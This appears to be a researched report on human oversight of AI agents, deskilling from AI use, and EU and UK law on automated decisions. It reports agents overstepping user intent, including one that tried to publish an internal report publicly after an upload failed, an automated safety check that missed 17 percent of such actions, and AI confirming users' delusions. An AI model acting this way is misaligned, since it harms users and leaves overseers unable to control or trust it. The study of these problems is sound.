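The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and many real cases are harder to judge. Anthropic's earlier account describes a test of the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check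 has to infer the user's intent, which the user already knows. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so attentive people do stop some of what the check lets through.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or 20 times in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

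The change delegates part of the supervision as well as the work. Its effect on users' control depends on how they supervised before. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission requests switched off, and the check adds a safeguard to those. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Users keep their meta-autonomy because they can return to manual approval, although many people never change a default.

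### Supervising plans instead of steps

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests for a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people look harder at some kinds of request than at others. The 97 percent rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The evidence of how much people miss comes from the planted commands.

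A more hopeful reading is that people supervise well if they do it at the right level. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's goals, and it arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. A single command may be hard to interpret out of context, and refusing it holds up work already under way. However, users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds about what they want. The 39 percent figure shows that people act on their opinions about plans, but not how many dangerous plans they would catch.

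Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage from February, offers some support for this reading. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

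The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who stop approving each step can no longer refuse a step beforehand, so some of their interruptions replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Across all users, only 32 percent of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical context, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. These figures don't show whether those were the turns that needed correcting.

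Other figures in the study suggest that people supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision is harder. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in the most complex. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could watch an uneventful display. Such stretches were rare, and the typical turn lasted 45 seconds. On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Users don't have to watch continuously if the agent asks at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

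Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this advice for coding agents, although the advice also suits the company. The advice is less certain in other fields. Developers can run a program to see whether it works and compare versions before release. Anthropic notes that people may not be able to step back from close supervision in the same way where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it. A patient's treatment plan is one example, since a doctor can't try it out and then return the patient to their earlier condition.

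### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising automated decisions damages the abilities people need to supervise them.

1. The user of an AI agent has work to finish and must at the same time act as its overseer, judging each action and foreseeing its consequences.
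2. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests.
3. Users who rely on shortcuts get less practice in careful checking. They lose skill and lose track of the work, so they notice even less.
4. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train the next version. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next round of users less attentive still.

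The first two steps fit the experiments well. People who stop only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands are not reading them properly. The third step concerns change over months or years, which a decline within a single session does not establish, because a tired reviewer may recover by the next morning. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes largely from research on skill loss and from developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged. They present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop and have not measured it. The loop could arise without bad intentions if a developer treats every approval as a careful one. The developer could break it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right.

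Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Anthropic's usage data slightly supports the objection. Experienced users interrupt more than new ones, when they should interrupt less if supervising simply wore people down. But the data covers the people who kept using the product, and more interruptions don't necessarily mean better-judged ones.

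Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records of the agent's work would solve only part of the problem, although many of their own proposals are tools of this kind. They point out that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader to the agent's view, and that no screen design can prevent fatigue on a long shift. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, explanations made no significant difference. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this would depend on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if those people are no longer checking.

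Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people do badly at approving hundreds of small actions, and neither thinks more approvals would help. They disagree about having people supervise plans instead. Anthropic considers this how skilled users supervise, while Mitchell and colleagues count trusting the plan among the shortcuts.

An incident inside Anthropic shows why reviewing only an agent's plan is risky. An employee's agent was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. The employee could have read the original plan carefully and had good reason to approve it, because the agent chose to publish the report only after the upload failed. Reviewing plans can keep a person in charge of an agent's aims, but the steps it takes have to be monitored in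 some other way.

It is also unclear whether people can keep judging plans well once they no longer see how the steps turn out. Researchers could test this by planting faults in plans, as Anthropic planted commands in permission requests, and following the same users for a year. If users who had handed over all the steps caught as many faults at the end as at the beginning, the hopeful reading would have much better support. If they caught fewer than users who still did some of the work by hand, that would suggest Mitchell and colleagues' concern applies to more than tired people clicking "approve".

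## Effects of delegation on skill, judgement and personal choice

A personal agent is an AI agent that runs errands for one user. OpenAI's Dots, for example, browse the web, send email and buy things for their users. After a year of handing over errands, a user might be worse at tasks such as comparing insurance policies. The user might also have come to rely on the agent's view of what is sensible or right, or might face fewer choices because the agent settles most matters without asking.

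Delegation can affect skill, judgement and personal choice separately. An executive whose assistant has booked every flight for years makes fewer choices about travel, but could probably still book a flight. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, and follows its recommendation, has lost no skill but has let the chatbot's answer replace their own judgement.

Losing a skill does not always reduce autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want using satellite navigation. On this view, losing a skill reduces people's power over their lives only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge what is important to them or to act on that judgement.

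### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

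*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences (odds ratio 0.69). All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they saw the decrease in most of the doctors.

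The study was not randomised, so the software may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. By subtraction, about half of the later patients got the software, and if staff tended to use it for people at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, but chance alone could produce that pattern if some centres had unusually high rates in the first three months.

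A later trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. (Mori was also an author of the Polish study, according to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*.) The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

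| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. But the trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year to improve between those phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

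Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients during the same months in which they used the software on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software. If doctors have picked up a bad habit of waiting for the software to mark a spot, they may be able to unlearn it.

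Even if the decline is real, it has to be weighed against the extra adenomas the software finds. *Colorectal Cancer*, a medical review, reports a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a fifth. At that rate of improvement, the Polish doctors would have found adenomas in about 34 percent of assisted colonoscopies. If using the software lowered their unaided rate to 22.4 percent, the overall detection rate would rise only if they used it in more than about half of all colonoscopies. This estimate combines figures from different studies, but it suggests that occasional use could be worse than either constant use or none. The benefit to health is also uncertain. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

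At most, the Polish doctors lost some skill at a task they perform for other people, which is not a loss of control over their own lives. But the loss affects whether their hospitals could go back to working without the system. If the decline disappears after some months of unaided practice, the hospitals keep that option, though patients examined on the first day of an unexpected outage would still get a worse examination.

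### Skills that never form

People can also delegate a task before they have learned to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

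The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

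The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI. This is a problem if programmers are expected to supervise AI-written code, because they need this skill to do it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

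| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
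| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Programmers who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were very small and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. A follow-up experiment could assign some people at random to ask for explanations.

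Participants in the trial also spent about an hour learning Trio for a flat fee, and their jobs did not depend on it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older chat model, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to leave people knowing even less. An earlier pilot with 20 people found a gap in the same direction. In two other pilots, between a quarter and a third of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. They may just have wanted to finish quickly, but their behaviour shows how hard it can be to keep people practising once a shortcut is available.

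No programmer in the trial lost an ability they had before. They completed a task but passed up a chance to learn, which is a change in habit and may be a sensible one. A freelancer who will never use Trio again has lost nothing that matters. But a junior developer who learns every new tool this way, and whose employer expects them to check the AI's work, may after a few years be unable to tell when the AI is wrong or to work without it. That developer would then have fewer real options. Showing how often this happens would take a study lasting years.

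AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared only six doctors, but found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9 percent described using AI for work previously beyond their reach. This figure rests on the developers' own accounts, and Microsoft sells AI tools. Such use gives developers options they did not have, even if they never master the underlying skill. But according to the paper, AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people who use it beyond their own expertise may not notice its mistakes.

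### Deferring to the system's judgement

Whether someone's beliefs and values are still their own is much harder to measure than skill, which a quiz can test. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their real values, or their actions do not fit those values.

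Someone might use an AI while deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first although they care more about the forest. Or they might be short of time and have the AI write their public comment, which then fails to express their position. In that last case, their beliefs and values are intact, and they could have written the comment themselves.

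The researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely reveals what someone values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe rating meant, for example, that the AI had confirmed a delusion, or that the user systematically left moral judgements to it. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

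| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, at 0.076 percent of conversations, but that rate would mean 76,000 cases a day if people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot. Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people discussed personal matters, appearing in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software.

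The figures are rough. Claude models rated Claude's own conversations, and although more than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told the AI. For this reason, they think they probably undercounted actual harm.

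In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted and showed signs of regret. This makes sense, since people who believe something false do not feel misled. Training an AI on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers for training and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

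Deference alone doesn't show that someone has lost autonomy. Sharma and colleagues point out that people reasonably defer to doctors, and a user who asks for advice and follows it may be doing what they would have chosen after a week's thought. The 0.076 percent figure therefore measures risk. The strongest evidence of actual loss comes from the 0.018 percent of conversations (about 270 in the sample) that showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me".

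Even regret is ambiguous, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is bad, and the study has no comparison group of people who wrote without AI. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, gives better evidence of cause and effect. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. This shift is a loss of control if the writers would reject it on reflection, but it could be ordinary persuasion if the model gave them a good argument.

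### What people want to hand over and what they want to keep

Having fewer occasions to choose would hardly matter if people delegated only what they did not care about. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if the AI could do all of it.

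| Area of life | Average | Wanted AI to do all of it | Wanted AI to do none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% | Not given |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | Not given | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Most answers fell between the extremes. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, but this effect was much smaller. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

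These results suggest that people decide what to delegate based partly on how much they trust the machine and only slightly on how much they value doing the task. If so, they may delegate more as agents improve, even in areas they now keep for themselves. But the survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether the same person's limits change over time.

The survey's researchers conclude that people often favour what they call "bounded autonomy", delegating the work but keeping the final decision. For instance, one participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. The researchers' count only partly supports this conclusion. Among 2,156 descriptions of how an AI should do a task, 66.2 percent asked it to help or work alongside the person and 48.0 percent asked it to do the work itself, but only 8.8 percent explicitly kept the right to review, approve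 or override. People may have taken that right for granted, or they may not think about it until something goes wrong. In the second case, designers should not wait for users to ask for it.

Communication had the largest share of survey participants who wanted to delegate everything, yet many of the regrets that Sharma and colleagues found were about messages. The two findings may concern different kinds of message, since few people mind how an AI words a reply to a landlord. But permission to "handle my email" also covers messages to a former partner. The survey participants were unusually comfortable with AI, with 61.9 percent reporting a positive attitude towards it. They were also judging imaginary agents, so the survey measured their preferences about delegation rather than its effects on their autonomy.

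### Personal agents and choices that never come up

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes, and the agent compares 40 pairs and orders one. The user has made the important choice, to take up running, and may be glad to skip the rest. But the agent has also decided how to weigh price against comfort, and whether the maker's treatment of its workers counts. The user may never realize that there was a decision to make about the workers, though the question might have come up if they had seen the options themselves.

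An agent that asks before it buys still makes part of the choice. If it shows the user three products, the user chooses among them but doesn't decide which three to see. Shops and search engines have long narrowed people's options in much the same way, so agents should be compared with how people shopped before, when many bought whatever was at the front of the shelf. Someone who has stayed with an expensive electricity supplier for ten years out of inertia was hardly exercising a choice. If they tell an agent to save money and it switches them to a cheaper supplier, it may bring their life closer to what they want.

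A developer could test how much choice a shopping agent removes. For a random tenth of purchases, the agent would show all the options without a recommendation and record what the user picks. If users nearly always pick what the agent would have bought, or something they consider just as good, delegation takes little from them except the work of choosing. If they often pick something else and care about the difference, the agent is replacing their preferences with its own or its maker's.

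Users have reason to check whose interests an agent serves, because a company that earns a commission on sales may build one that favours certain shops. An agent without this bias can still negotiate badly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites experiments in which consumers whose agents ran on weaker models got worse deals in negotiations with other agents. If better models cost more, people who can afford only a weak agent may lose money through no choice of their own. People who refuse to use an agent may have to negotiate against other people's agents on their own.

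The case for personal agents is strongest for people who have few options without them. If a booking site does not work with screen-reading software, a blind person may have to ask a relative to arrange a trip, and explain where they are going and why. An agent that can use the site lets them book privately. They delegate the booking either way, but the agent gives them more control over it. Someone who reads the local language badly could benefit similarly from an agent that fills in a tenancy application, provided it explains what the form commits them to. Trials with such users would show how reliably agents provide these benefits.

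An agent might help people reflect. For example, it could ask what they want from a new job before searching for vacancies, or set out several views of a quarrel instead of naming a culprit. Sharma and colleagues rate an AI that helps people clarify their values in this way as having no potential to distort their judgement. There is still little evidence of lasting benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term gain in psychological health or well-being. However, people can think more clearly about a decision without feeling better, so those trials leave open whether AI helps people reflect.

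## Legal rights to a human decision and duties of human oversight

A user can switch off a shopping agent they dislike, but a borrower cannot switch off a bank's automated lending system, because the bank delegated the decision. The law can protect the borrower by giving decision subjects a right to have a person take part in the decision, or by imposing a duty of human oversight on whoever builds or uses the system. A regulator can enforce such a duty even if nobody complains, whereas a right does little for people who never learn that software decided their case, like many of Michigan's claimants. But a duty also does little if the overseers cannot do what the law expects of them.

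### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right of this kind is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

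The GDPR does not define "solely" in its rule on solely automated decisions. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, however, an organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve" at the end. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. An overloaded examiner does not have time to do this, even with the authority to change the decision.

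Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

According to the preamble, a law may authorise software to monitor fraud and tax evasion, for example, so governments can still delegate such decisions for security. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

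Because of these exceptions, Article 22 often gives people the right to have a human reconsider a decision, not to have a human make it. A lender relying on one of them may automatically refuse 1,000 applicants overnight and have staff review only the 30 who object. This costs far less than reviewing every file, and people who object often bring new evidence, for example that a debt on their record belongs to someone with the same name. But the right does not help applicants with equally good cases who do not object.

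### The SCHUFA judgment

Companies can also divide a decision between them, making it unclear which one must comply with Article 22. The leading judgment on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. The agency predicts whether people will repay their debts by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, and it passes the resulting scores to lenders.

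A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and remove entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to order anything more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

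The CJEU went through the three conditions in Article 22.

- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
- The effect must be legal or similarly significant. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

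The Court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee signs the refusal. On a narrower reading, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one for a decision it had not made, and the bank would generally not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the agency claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right.

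The SCHUFA judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it. A regulator can therefore act for people who do not know that software decided their case. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the relevant German statute provided one, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies calculate them. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* lists the questions the CJEU left to the German court, including whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan.

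It remains unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the right to a human decision to apply. Refusal rates alone don't show how much a lender relies on one. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants, its staff may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and finding the same unpaid debts. A regulator could test for reliance by giving loan officers identical files with different scores and checking whether their decisions change with the score.

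The judgment also makes the right to human intervention awkward to use. If the score counts as the decision, the person who reconsiders it works for the credit agency. That person can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan, so an applicant who successfully challenges the score still has to go back to the bank.

### Allowing automation and adding safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from February 2026. Most organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone without showing that one of the three exceptions applies. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions close to the old ones still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

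The Act also defines a decision as "solely automated" if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, so a lender that follows a credit score closely may still be making solely automated decisions. The CJEU's judgment does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, and could use them to require that reviewers have enough time and information, or to treat a quick glance as enough.

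The reform helps organisations that make large numbers of decisions, and it may also help their customers. A small lender that cannot afford to have staff read every file may be able to serve people it would otherwise turn away. But someone the software treats wrongly now has to act after the decision. The safeguards will work better for people with time, confidence and good records, which Robodebt's recipients often lacked.

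Outside Europe, Québec's private-sector privacy law requires a company that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing to tell the person so, no later than when it announces the decision. On request, the company must also disclose the personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person can submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the result. As Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* points out, Québec did not adopt the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. The law therefore covers decisions that would fall outside Article 22's main right, but it does not prohibit automated decisions if the company discloses the automation and offers a review.

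In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would address a real uncertainty, since a strict reading of "necessary" would exclude almost every loan because bank staff can make those decisions themselves. But it is unclear what "necessary" would still exclude if it no longer depended on whether a person could decide.

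The proposal also rewords the right as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that this abandons the general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also describes a move away from a ban with limited exceptions. The objection to the wording alone seems overstated, because allowing automated decisions in only three cases still forbids them in all others. Courts may, however, interpret a permission more broadly than an exception. The broader contract exception would matter more in practice.

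National governments in the Council appear to have resisted the change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise text seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers several changes to the GDPR but mentions none to automated decisions. Talks start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 stays as it is until the two institutions agree on a new text.

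### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead imposes duties on the companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, lending, public benefits, policing and border control, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

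The Act would probably not have covered MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes MiDAS's logic trees. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it would apply to simple programs as well as sophisticated ones.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second paragraph defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

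The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies the list to an examiner who checks an AI system's fraud findings.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it handles irregular earnings badly, and notice a sudden jump in findings |
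| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a "high risk" label makes innocent facts look suspicious |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80 percent chance of fraud or only a high rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a finding, or handle a claim by hand |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the fraud notices without also halting everyone's benefits |

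Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. The duty is more flexible than Article 22, but a deployer can fulfil it and still make decisions about people that no person has considered. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological problem, automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a warning on the screen might satisfy the clause without changing anyone's behaviour. Designers have better options, such as having examiners record their own view before they see the system's finding, and making findings as easy to reject as to accept. Article 14 sets no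 minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but its first paragraph includes the word "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as requiring providers to show in tests that oversight works.

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with authority have separately verified it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent. If both are fooled by the same lookalikes, the figure stays at 20 percent and the second check doesn't help. The rule also makes deployers miss more true matches. If each person independently rejects 5 percent of them, the pair will confirm only about 90 percent.

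EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception makes sense for an officer who has only seconds to find a dangerous suspect, but less so for an asylum decision that takes months.

All these rules depend on capable overseers. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warn that oversight is not a complete safeguard and requires AI literacy, training and authority. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, now only requires them to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. The separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems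 remains.

### The postponement

The same regulation postpones most of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 14. For systems in the listed fields, such as hiring and lending, they now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A company that sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same design to thousands of employers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those used to decide benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A job applicant may never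 have the same protection if the employer keeps an old system.

The exemption spares companies from rebuilding or withdrawing products that were lawful at launch, but it may also discourage improvements. If redesigning the review screen to make errors easier to spot counts as a significant change, the provider would have to bring the whole system into compliance, and might prefer to leave the screen as it is. Competition should limit this problem, since a recruitment program that goes years without improving will probably lose customers to better ones.

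The European Union gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a provider might spend heavily on an oversight system that a regulator later rejects, and companies in different countries might receive conflicting advice. Rushing the duty could also produce poor oversight, because providers might add stop buttons and warning messages to be safe without testing whether they help.

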